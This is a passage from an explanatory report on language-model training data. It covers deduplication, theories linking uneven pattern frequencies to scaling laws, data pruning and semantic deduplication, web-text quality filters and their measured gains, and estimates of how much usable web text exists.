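| One copy of each near-identical page | 51.51 |
| The same, and one copy of each repeated passage | 52.14 |
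| The same pages, with repeated passages removed by suffix array in separate shards | 52.79 |
| The same pages, with the number of copies kept depending on the passage | 52.90 |
| All pages, with the number of copies kept depending on the passage | 52.92 |

Removing near-identical pages again failed to help, even though it removed 84% of the text. Removing repeated passages helped, but keeping exactly one copy of each was worse than keeping a varying number. The last two versions keep most copies of a short passage that appears only a few times and start from a single copy for anything longer than 512 characters. The top three scores are too close to rank, and these models trained on only a small part of the full data set.

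Wang and colleagues read samples of the repeated text and found that passages with many copies were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and other template text. Passages with a few copies were more often ordinary paragraphs and quotations.

Some developers now remove all duplicates and then decide which pages to repeat. *K2-V2* (2025) deduplicated 99 snapshots together, partly to control how often each kind of text appeared in training. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes rehydration, which uses the number of copies each page originally had to decide how many to put back. Rehydration improved the models even in languages where deduplication alone had done little or nothing.

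## Why new text mostly repeats what a model has learned

Much of the repeated content on the web concerns common facts. Millions of pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, while the name of a village's last blacksmith may appear on only one.

Several theories use this imbalance to explain why loss falls slowly as training text grows. If most new text is familiar, developers could in principle train on much less of it by choosing the informative parts. In the largest experiment described below, such selection reduced a language model's training steps by about 20%.

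### How fast unfamiliar patterns run out

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studies about the simplest learner possible. Each example contains one pattern, which could be a fact, a word or a rule of grammar. The learner remembers every pattern it has met and fails on any it hasn't. If pattern i turns up with probability p<sub>i</sub>, the learner's chance of failing on the next example, after n examples, is

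E<sub>n</sub> = Σ p<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>

Here (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup> is the chance that pattern i hasn't turned up yet, and p<sub>i</sub> is the chance that it comes next.

If there were 1,000 equally common patterns, the learner would fail on fewer than 0.005% of new examples after meeting 10,000. Real text is much less even. The most common word in English appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third, a regularity called Zipf's law. In a more general version, the probability of the i-th most common pattern is proportional to i<sup>−(1+a)</sup>, and a larger value of a makes rare patterns rarer. The share of new examples that the learner fails on then follows in three steps:

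1. After n examples, the learner has met most patterns with a probability above 1/n and few of those below it.
2. The pattern with a probability of exactly 1/n has a rank, k, that is proportional to n<sup>1/(1+a)</sup>.
3. The probabilities of all the patterns rarer than that one add up to an amount proportional to k<sup>−a</sup>, which is n<sup>−a/(1+a)</sup>.

So a/(1+a) corresponds to the data exponent in a scaling law. Setting it to Chinchilla's 0.28 gives a = 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. Setting it to the refitted exponent of 0.366 gives a value for a of about 0.58.

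The next table uses a = 0.39. A learner trains on one batch of examples, then on a second batch of the same size from the same source.

| Examples in each batch | Different patterns in the first batch | New patterns in the second batch | Share of the second batch with a pattern missing from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 130 | 15% |
| 1 million | 29,000 | 19,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 billion | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 0.3% |

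Even if no two examples shared a sentence, about 98% of the second million examples would contain only patterns from the first million. Learning from the second million lowers the share of examples the learner fails on from 2.1% to 1.7%, an 18% fall. The data term in the Chinchilla formula falls by the same percentage when the amount of text doubles.

The match isn't evidence for the theory, because a can be chosen to reproduce any exponent between 0 and 1. Independent evidence would have to come from measuring how common patterns are in real text, and word frequencies, the obvious thing to measure, don't fit. Hutter notes that a is close to zero for single words, which would make the exponent close to zero too. If the theory is right, models must be learning something whose frequency falls faster than that of words.

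Hutter tested his learner on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the different words appeared only once. A power law fitted the error reasonably well at first, but later the error fell faster because a book has a limited vocabulary. Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning and doesn't know whether the link between a and the exponent holds for other learners. A neural network can also generalise, so once it has learned to add, it doesn't have to be trained on every sum.

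### Learning one skill at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar reasoning to neural networks. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Models learn the most useful pieces first, and how often each piece is useful follows a power law.

In this theory, a model has to meet a piece τ times before learning it, whereas Hutter's learner needs only one example. After D examples, the rarest piece the model has learned has a probability of about τ/D. This gives the same exponent, a/(1+a). The model learns each piece suddenly, but the average loss falls smoothly because there are so many pieces.

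Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. The researchers made each puzzle's frequency inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.4. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss followed a power law. But the theory predicted the exponents only roughly. During training, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45, compared with the predicted 0.29.

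The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell gradually over several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if most tokens depend on several pieces of knowledge, but they acknowledge that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual.

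They also looked for the pieces directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that a group's size should be proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.08. They measured an exponent of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

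That is too imprecise to be much of a test. The same method gave 1.1 on the puzzles, where the true power was known to be 1.4. The difference between 1.08 and 1.24 also matters a great deal for estimates of extra data, since they correspond to data exponents of about 0.08 and 0.19.

A better test compares the exponents for data and model size. If the model-size exponent is a, the theory predicts a data exponent of a/(1+a). Chinchilla's published model-size exponent of 0.34 gives 0.25, fairly close to the published data exponent of 0.28. The refit has a model-size exponent of 0.348, which gives 0.26, but its data exponent is 0.366. The theory therefore fits the corrected Chinchilla constants poorly, though it roughly fit the published ones. Before that correction, Michaud and colleagues had compared exponents from many studies and found them "too messy" to support or contradict the theory.

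*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) explains scaling differently. It proposes a Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the time needed grows in proportion to the number of skills. The model predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps. This matches the refit better, because the refit's two exponents are nearly equal and every training step used new text.

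*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a scaling law without explicitly assuming that frequencies follow a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data built in layers, much as sentences are built from phrases. Once a model learns one layer, the next is easier to learn, so its error can stay high for a while and then drop sharply.

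Uneven frequencies are therefore enough to produce a scaling law, but nobody has shown that they cause the one for language models.

### Choosing the informative examples

If most new examples are familiar, it makes sense to leave the familiar ones out, which is called data pruning. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) worked out what pruning could achieve for a perceptron, a very simple network that separates points into two groups with a straight boundary.

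Once the perceptron knows roughly where the boundary is, a random point usually lies well to one side of it and adds almost no information. Points close to the boundary add much more. If a developer keeps only those, and keeps a smaller fraction as the collection grows, each new point can add about one nat of information indefinitely, and the error falls exponentially. Reducing the error from 3% to 2% would then take a few well-chosen examples, whereas with random examples it might take ten times as much data.

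This depends on three conditions:

- **The developer must prune harder as the collection grows.** If they always keep the same fraction, the error eventually returns to a power law.
- **The ranking must be accurate.** If the boundary used to rank the points is 10 degrees off, then with a lot of data there is no benefit in keeping less than 24% of them. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.
- **There must be plenty of data to start with.** With little data, keeping the easy examples works better, because the network hasn't learned the basics.

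Sorscher and colleagues then trained image classifiers on three standard data sets and found that the error could fall faster than a power law. But on ImageNet, the largest of the three, they could discard only about 20% of the pictures without losing accuracy, and most of the ten ranking methods they compared did poorly. All the methods discarded too many pictures from some categories, so the researchers had to rebalance the categories. ImageNet's makers had already selected its pictures carefully, so a raw web collection may contain more pictures that can be discarded.

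*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, argues that methods that score each example generally work badly when they keep 30% or less of the data, which is where the largest gains were expected.

Selecting examples may also help less with text than with the perceptron. A perfect selector for Hutter's learner would keep one example of each pattern, or about 29,000 of the first million. The share of patterns still to learn would then fall in proportion to the number of examples kept raised to the power −0.39, instead of −0.28 without selection. Making that share ten times smaller would take 370 times more examples instead of 3,700. This is a large reduction, but the error would still follow a power law. One well-placed point helps to fix the perceptron's whole boundary, but learning the name of one village's blacksmith doesn't help a model learn the name of the next village's.

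The selector would also have to search as much raw text as before to find the rare patterns. Pruning can therefore save a lot of computing power without reducing the amount of human-written text needed.

### Pages with the same meaning

The perceptron method needs labelled examples, and web text has no labels. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, instead look for semantic duplicates, which contain nearly the same information but differ in their details, such as two sentences with some of the words swapped for synonyms. Their method has four steps:

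1. A language model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for documents with similar meanings.
2. A program sorts the embeddings into clusters. The researchers used 11,000 clusters for text.
3. Within each cluster, the program compares every pair of documents using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.
4. Documents above a chosen similarity count as duplicates, and the program keeps one from each group.

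Abbas and colleagues distinguish semantic duplicates from data that is merely redundant, such as photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks. Each extra photograph adds less than the one before, but it isn't a version of the same picture. A looser cut-off also removes more of this redundant data.

Removing 37% of the data from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, caused no loss of accuracy, and removing 50% lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. The reported gain for text was much smaller, a 15% reduction in training on the C4 dataset. This may be partly because C4's makers had already removed many repeated passages.

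In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) added a second round of pruning. After removing semantic duplicates, they clustered the remaining documents again and discarded the most typical ones, those closest to the centre of each cluster. They started with web pages already deduplicated with MinHash, so any gain was in addition to that from ordinary deduplication.

A model with 6.7 billion parameters was trained on the best 100 billion tokens from a pool of 400 billion. It needed 20% fewer training steps to match the perplexity of a model trained on random pages, and its final score on 16 language tasks was about 2% higher. Choosing the pages used about a fifth of the computing power saved.

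However, the selected text made the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Tirumala and colleagues found that the held-out web pages closely resembled pages in the training set, often the kind that D4 discards. The models did better on other text, including a large set of questions and instructions with answers. Under a scaling law based only on loss on web pages, D4 would therefore appear to make models worse, and the estimate of how much extra data they need would rise even though the model had become more useful.

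Semantic deduplication is now fairly common, and NVIDIA includes it in its software for preparing training data. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used it with MinHash to remove about 80% of the documents in a collection of FineWeb pages about manufacturing. FineWeb still contains many plain copies from different snapshots, so the 80% figure can't be read as the share of reworded text.

The evidence in CuraWeb is clearer because Li and colleagues searched for similar meanings only after removing documents with similar wording. In the worst remaining cluster, 99.96% of the documents were duplicates. But a fixed similarity cut-off also deleted useful technical documents that merely resembled each other. Li and colleagues replaced the cut-off with a weighted vote for documents whose similarity was between 0.90 and 1.00, which kept many of the useful ones.

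### One example per gigabyte

In a popular forum argument, a commenter claimed that a model might read a gigabyte of text before finding one example that tests a concept it lacks. The commenter's example was whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a kilogram of toasters. People rarely write such things down, and a model can predict most other sentences without understanding them.

A gigabyte of English is about 250 million tokens. A concept that appears once per gigabyte would therefore appear about 1,200 times in the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on, and about 144,000 times in Qwen3's 36 trillion. If a model still hasn't learned the concept, either the concept is much rarer than that or the model needs very many examples. The argument is plausible for one particular concept, but a concept that appears once per gigabyte isn't rare by the standards of modern training sets.

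An estimate of one new example per gigabyte looks far too low for unfamiliar material in general. By the Chinchilla formula, about an eighth of GPT-3's loss was still in the data term, which more text would reduce. Hutter's toy model of a learner also suggests a higher number. If every token is an example, a gigabyte would contain about 150,000 examples with patterns missing from GPT-3's training text. If only one token in 1,000 is an example, there would still be about 1,000. Both figures depend on the toy model.

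*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of Olmo, an open model, for tasks equivalent to test questions but worded differently, including programming problems. These matches were rare in the training data, but most test questions had at least one. So a large web collection may well contain an example of an unusual task, along with an enormous amount of text that doesn't help with it.

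### Why some repetition helps

The table for Hutter's learner makes repetition look almost useless, because that learner needs only one example of each pattern. Suppose it needed 100, as the quantization model allows. After a million examples, the next one would fall into one of three groups:

| Pattern in the next example | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Already learned | 91.5% |
| Met before, but fewer than 100 times | 6.4% |
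| Never met | 2.1% |

Examples that repeat a half-learned pattern are three times as common as examples that contain a new one. A new page with no new ideas can therefore still help if it mentions something that has appeared only a few times in the training data. Deleting every page whose content has appeared before would remove these useful repeats along with the useless ones.

An experiment in *D4* supports repeating well-chosen text. Tirumala and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens in three ways, then measured their perplexity (lower is better) on text from outside the web collections. The model that saw 40 billion random tokens once had a perplexity of 16.27. Training twice on a random half of those tokens raised it to 16.39, while training twice on the half chosen by D4 lowered it to 16.10, so repeating the chosen half helped more than training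 on the other half. The differences are small, but they were larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The input gap also depends on how many examples a model needs of each piece of knowledge. In the quantization model, a learner that needs 100 examples has to train on 100 times as much text as one that needs a single example, so this difference alone would explain a factor of 100 in the gap if models need 100 examples and people need one. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and Michaud and colleagues don't estimate the real number for language models.

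## How much web text is worth training on

Developers use quality filters to remove useless pages, such as lists of random keywords, and the strictest filters discard more than 90% of English web text. A model trained on the remaining text can match other models on exam questions with one-seventh to one-ninth as much training text. The reduction is smaller on broader tests, and with enough computing power, unfiltered text can produce a better model.

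Here, the value of a text means how much it raises a model's test scores per token of training. To measure it, researchers train identical models on the same number of tokens from different collections and compare their scores. The result depends on the test, since a page of celebrity gossip may help with everyday language but not with physics. It also depends on how much text the model trains on in total, because the model learns less from a good page each time it repeats it.

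### Karpathy on the quality of the web

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a random document from a leading developer's training set is usually garbage, such as a string of stock tickers, and that anything like a Wall Street Journal article is rare. He thinks models have to be so large partly because they use most of their capacity to memorise this garbage.

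In a 2024 remark that Willison (2024) copied to his blog, Karpathy called training "very wasteful" because it makes models memorise the internet, including facts that hardly anyone needs, and because examples of thinking come mixed with knowledge. He expected models to rewrite the training data in a better form for later models. Eventually, he thought, a model as small as GPT-2, trained on a perfect data set, would seem very capable by the standards of 2024, though it might lack some facts about chemistry.

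Both statements rest on experience rather than measurement. Karpathy has worked with this kind of data, which gives his view some weight, but he gave no figures. Looking at random documents is also a poor way to judge how much of the text is useful, because a ten-word page counts as much as a long article. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that coding models kept misunderstanding his nanochat project because they remembered too much typical code from the internet, but this is evidence from one unusual project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that storing extra facts takes computing power but doubts that they hinder a model. He suspects that somebody equally clever who knew far less would be worse at most things.

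### How a quality filter works

Most filters have the same steps:

1. A program applies heuristic rules, which are simple checks that don't require understanding the page.
2. Developers choose a set of good examples and take a random sample of ordinary web pages.
3. They train a classifier, a small and fast model, to tell the two sets apart.
4. The classifier gives every page in the archive a score.
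5. Developers choose a cutoff and discard every page that scores below it.

Penedo and colleagues looked for new filtering rules for FineWeb by computing more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same web snapshot. They found 16 possible rules, trained models to test each one, and kept three. These remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least two thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the three rules removed 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. Of the rules borrowed from C4, the one that deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation helped most, but the researchers left it out because it removed 30% of the tokens.

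The classifier's score doesn't quite measure quality. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier would give a page the score

s = p<sub>good</sub> / (p<sub>good</sub> + p<sub>web</sub>)

- p<sub>good</sub> is how common that kind of page is among the good examples.
- p<sub>web</sub> is how common it is in the ordinary sample.

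Suppose news reports are 5% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while step-by-step answers to questions are 20% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The news reports would score 0.33 and the answers 0.995. A filter with a high cutoff would discard the news reports even though the developers had included some among their good examples.

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier whose examples of good text were mostly questions and answers. The classifier gave many well-written, informative pages a 0% chance of being high quality, possibly because it had learned to treat the style of a news article as a sign of low quality.

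FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. The classifier scores text from 0 to 5, and the minimum score determines how much is kept. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a minimum of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 9%, and a minimum of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36%. Neither figure measures how much of the web is good, because the developers chose the minimum score.

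*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl passes some widely used filters.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50% |
| Not too much repetition within the page | 45% |
| In English | 28% |
| All the heuristic rules used for RefinedWeb | 13% |
| The same, plus deduplication and a strict classifier | 2% |

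Most of the 98% of the web rejected in the last row failed the language rule, which rejects even a good Polish newspaper. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the web is garbage.

### What strict filters gained

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value. They prompted it to focus on primary and middle school pupils, so that the ratings wouldn't favour the abstracts of research papers. They then trained a classifier to imitate the ratings with much less compute, and ran it on all of FineWeb.

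A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, and 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC.

The other influential experiment of 2024 was *DataComp-LM*, a contest in which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the model and the training program so that only the choice of text could affect the result. They supplied an archive of 240 trillion tokens and ran 416 experiments of their own. Their main measure, Core, averages scores on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100.

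A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text filtered only by heuristic rules scored 27.5. The best additional filter, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, raised the score to 30.2, while instead choosing pages that many other pages link to lowered it to 26.1.

The choice of good examples mattered more than the type of classifier. In a test with a larger model, using Wikipedia articles as the good examples gave a Core score of 35.7, while using a mixture of instructions with answers and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" gave 41.0. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgements of quality helped little in choosing text.

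They then varied the cutoff for the best classifier, using models with 7 billion parameters.

| Share of pages kept | Core, 22 tasks | MMLU | Extended, 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

The strictest cutoff scored highest on Core and MMLU, but the 10% and 15% cutoffs did equally well on the broadest measure. The MMLU scores are close to the 25% a model would get by guessing, so they are weak evidence.

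The contest's rules favour strict filters. At every size, the archive contains about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on, so a developer can discard 98% of the text without repeating any of the rest. The results are a good guide for developers with more text than they can use, but less so for those running out.

Li and colleagues replaced a third of the final data set with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from a programming site, which developers usually consider better than web pages. The Core score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same change raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 for a model trained on C4, an older and less strictly filtered data set. On these tests, the best few percent of the web seems to be at least as useful as the sources people would choose by hand.

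### Keeping more of the text

Strict filtering leaves little text for a large model. Without near-duplicates, FineWeb-Edu contains about 0.2 trillion tokens and the DataComp-LM data set about 1 trillion, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to keep more text without lowering benchmark scores.

When the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers were run on the same snapshot of the web, only 10% of the pages that at least one classifier rated as high quality were chosen by both. One filter may therefore reject a page that another would rate highly.

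Su and colleagues combined three classifiers. Each one ranked all the pages and divided them into 20 equal groups, and each page kept the best of its three ranks. The combination rated 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the separate classifiers. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 59.4% on ten tests when trained on this larger selection, and 58.0% to 58.4% when trained on a single classifier's selection. The extra text was therefore about as good as the text a single classifier would have kept.

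The heuristic rules also discarded good pages, removing 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. When Su and colleagues stopped applying the rules to those pages, the MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, and the average on the other tests hardly changed.

To test how useful each group of pages was for training, they took a model that was 70% of the way through training and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, about a third of them from that group. They then sorted the groups into five levels by test score. The lowest level held only 9% of the tokens, and the middle one held 46%. The pages had already passed a language filter and deduplication, so these figures don't describe the whole web, but they suggest that most distinct English web text is mediocre rather than useless.

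The complete Nemotron-CC data set nearly matched the DataComp-LM set on MMLU (53.0% against 53.4%) and had four times as much distinct original text. A model trained for longer, on 15 trillion tokens with about half from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 of the same size. Its average lead across ten tests was only half a point. Nemotron-CC also includes text rewritten by a model, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the filter.

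### Text that resembles the test

A filter can raise test scores by choosing pages that look like the tests. Nait Saada and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained models on increasingly strict selections from a web archive. Scores on the easier half of ARC generally rose as the cutoff tightened. But with most sets of good examples, the models' loss on those examples fell and then rose. With two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the whole archive.

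Their explanation follows from the formula for the classifier's score. A strict filter selects pages like the good examples that least resemble ordinary web text, and these happen to be closest to the tests. They conclude that filters work mainly by removing bad text and advise against searching for a tiny "golden" subset.

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, deliberately selected web pages that resemble test questions. They ranked 10 million pages by similarity to practice questions from ten tests, then trained a classifier to find similar pages in the rest of the archive. After training more than 500 models, they estimated that training on pages chosen by the DataComp-LM filter takes 2.1 times as much computing power to reach the same average score on the ten tests. Their method improved scores on nine of the ten,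 but the models did worse on a broader range of abilities.

Two experiments address this objection. Mizrahi and colleagues repeated the selection with 39 different tests as the target. On the original ten tests, their models still matched or beat those trained with the DataComp-LM filter, so at least part of the gain carries over to tests that weren't targeted. Li and colleagues found pages in their data that contained an MMLU question and one of its answer options, and deleted the matching questions and options. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so the gain probably doesn't come from models memorising the answers.

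Filters still change what a model is good at. Su and colleagues trained the same model on FineWeb-Edu with each of its two cutoffs.

| Test | Minimum score of 2 | Minimum score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder questions | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.5% | 30.0% |
| MMLU | 42.4% | 42.9% |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 75.4% | 70.7% |
| PIQA (how to do practical tasks) | 79.5% | 76.4% |
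| Average of ten tests | 53.2% | 53.2% |

The stricter filter discarded another 4 trillion tokens without changing the average score. It raised scores for school science and lowered them for everyday scenes and practical tasks. Part of the drop may come from repetition, since the stricter set has far less distinct text.

Some of the losses don't appear in standard tests. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has more pages on education and history than FineWeb and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English, but better at predicting Wikipedia, research papers and code. Because the language rule keeps only English pages, developers of multilingual models need separate filters.

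The effect of filtering on rare knowledge is harder to judge. A page about a village's last blacksmith may be badly laid out and have no obvious educational value, and a strict filter would probably discard the only copy. Exam questions rarely cover such things, so the scores wouldn't reflect the loss. Combining several classifiers should keep some of these pages, but only if at least one classifier rates them highly.

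### More computing power favours looser filters

Strict filters become less useful as training runs grow. Goyal, Maini and colleagues showed this for models that match pictures with captions, in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024). They started with 128 million captioned pictures and a popular filter that keeps the best 10%. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, models that used the filtered set were 7.5 percentage points more accurate than models that used the full set. After about 450 million examples, the full set gave better results.

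By then the model had gone through the filtered pictures about 35 times, but would have gone through the full set only three or four times. Goyal and colleagues describe the error after n examples as a × n<sup>b</sup> + d, where d is the part that never disappears and b is a negative number that sets how quickly the rest shrinks. They assume that each repeat weakens b:

b<sub>k</sub> = b × (1/2)<sup>k/τ</sup>

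Here k is the number of earlier passes and τ is the number of passes after which an example has lost half its effect. A good picture has a stronger effect at first than a poor one, but after enough repeats it helps less than a poor picture the model has never seen. The best filter therefore depends on the amount of training. At 32 million examples, the best filter kept the top 10% to 20%, and at 640 million it was the loosest filter tested, which kept 40%.

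Language models rarely train on the same page 35 times, so the crossover may not come at the same point for text. But Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar trend in language models that hadn't repeated any text. The best selection was the top 3% at 10<sup>20</sup> calculations and a projected top 30% at 10<sup>23</sup>, ten times beyond their largest run. This suggests that larger models also benefit from more varied text. If the trend continued in a straight line, the best filter would keep everything in their lightly filtered archive at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, far less than today's largest runs use. But such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong.

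Mohri and colleagues made the strongest case against filtering. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and the part that passed each filter in the table above, then trained models of several sizes on each set for as long as training helped. A model with 15 million parameters did better on nearly all the filtered sets than on the raw text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the five filtered sets. At a billion parameters, one pass through the raw text gave a better result than any number of passes through the text that passed the RefinedWeb rules.

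They also deliberately added junk to the training text, including random strings of letters and real pages with the words in random order. The junk made small models worse, but it did less harm to larger ones. A model with 330 million parameters even improved when two thirds of its training text was shuffled pages. A shuffled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words are related, so a large enough model can learn something from it.

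False text that looks like good text does harm a model. If enough pages gave Copenhagen as the capital of France, a model would learn that. Mohri and colleagues had a language model check pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

The result doesn't mean that raw text is worth as much per token as filtered text, because Mohri and colleagues compared a large supply of poor text with a tiny supply of good text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million of the original 670 million tokens. Raw text also needed more passes to beat filtered text as the sample grew, from one pass at 670 million tokens to about ten at 10 billion. They estimate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules only at around 10<sup>30</sup> calculations, roughly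 2,000 times more than the largest current training runs use. Their small samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full archive, which probably makes raw text look better than it is.

### How much less text a filtered set needs

The experiments give quite different savings.

| Comparison | Test | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu against FineWeb | MMLU | About 9 times |
| DataComp-LM's set against Llama 2's | Core, 22 tasks | About 7 times |
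| Mizrahi and colleagues' selection against a lightly filtered archive | Average of ten tests | 2 to 5 times |

The first figure comes from comparing two points in Penedo and colleagues' results. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, and the FineWeb model reached 33% after 350 billion. The curves are fairly flat at these low scores, so a small error in a score would change the ratio of token counts a lot.

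In the second comparison, a model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens scored 48.9 on Core, almost the same as Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion. It scored higher on MMLU (50.8% to 45.8%) but lower on the 53-task average (31.8 to 34.1). Meta also trained Llama 2 with a different program, so not all of the difference comes from the text.

In the third and best-controlled comparison, Mizrahi and colleagues report reducing computing power by a factor of 4.7. Computing power is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so this reduction could come entirely from using less text with a model of the same size, or from shrinking the model and the text by a factor of about 2.2 each.

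These ratios also give a rough test of whether the discarded pages are "garbage". FineWeb-Edu keeps one token in 11.5. If the discarded pages taught a model nothing about MMLU questions, FineWeb would need 11.5 times as much text to reach the same score. It actually needs about nine times as much, so the discarded pages are nearly worthless for MMLU. Mizrahi and colleagues' selection keeps one token in ten but reduces the text needed by a factor of only 2 to 5. If the value of pages simply adds up, a discarded page is worth 13% to 40% as much as a selected one on their ten tests.

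After the same amount of training, the model trained on FineWeb generally had a lower loss on broad collections of web text than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter therefore did not reduce the training needed to predict ordinary web pages.

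## How much usable text there is

Developers can filter strictly only if they have text to spare. The public web holds about 500 trillion tokens, of which perhaps 100 trillion are worth training on. Training on those several times is equivalent to training once on about 300 trillion, or 1,000 times what GPT-3 trained on. The web contains far too little text to supply 10,000 times what GPT-3 trained on, or 1,000 times what a recent model did.

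### Counting the web

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) made Epoch AI's first estimate of the stock, meaning all the text that developers could in principle train on. They combined five methods and got a range of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion words, and all the technology companies together could get 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort over many years to record every text message, phone call and video meeting.

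They expected high-quality text, such as books, news, research papers and filtered web pages, to run out much sooner, between 2023 and 2027. They estimated that stock at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Qwen3's training set, at about 27 trillion words, is already larger than the top of that range.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the estimate under the same title. The new method starts from the number of pages in Google's index:

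1. Choose 100 words, some common and some rare, and measure how often each appears in a sample of clean web pages.
2. Look up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word is on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages.
3. Combine the 100 answers. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion.
4. Multiply by the average amount of text on a page, about 7,000 bytes or 1,750 tokens.
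5. Keep 10% to 40% of the total, the share judged good enough for training.
6. Multiply by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once.

After step 4, the total is 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The two central figures multiply to 440 trillion, so the published total presumably comes from combining the ranges. After step 6, the total, which Villalobos and colleagues call the effective stock, is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

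The weakest part of the estimate is probably the count of Google results. The researchers took it from Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. Using the ordinary page would roughly halve the estimate.

The stock may not be growing much either. Google's index has grown and shrunk over the past decade without a clear trend, even though more people are online. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since most studies find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may also be limiting the size of its index.

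The 2022 paper had estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, so the new figure was some 30 times higher. Villalobos and colleagues give two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had proved at least as good as books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. Experiments had also shown that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

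### When the text runs out

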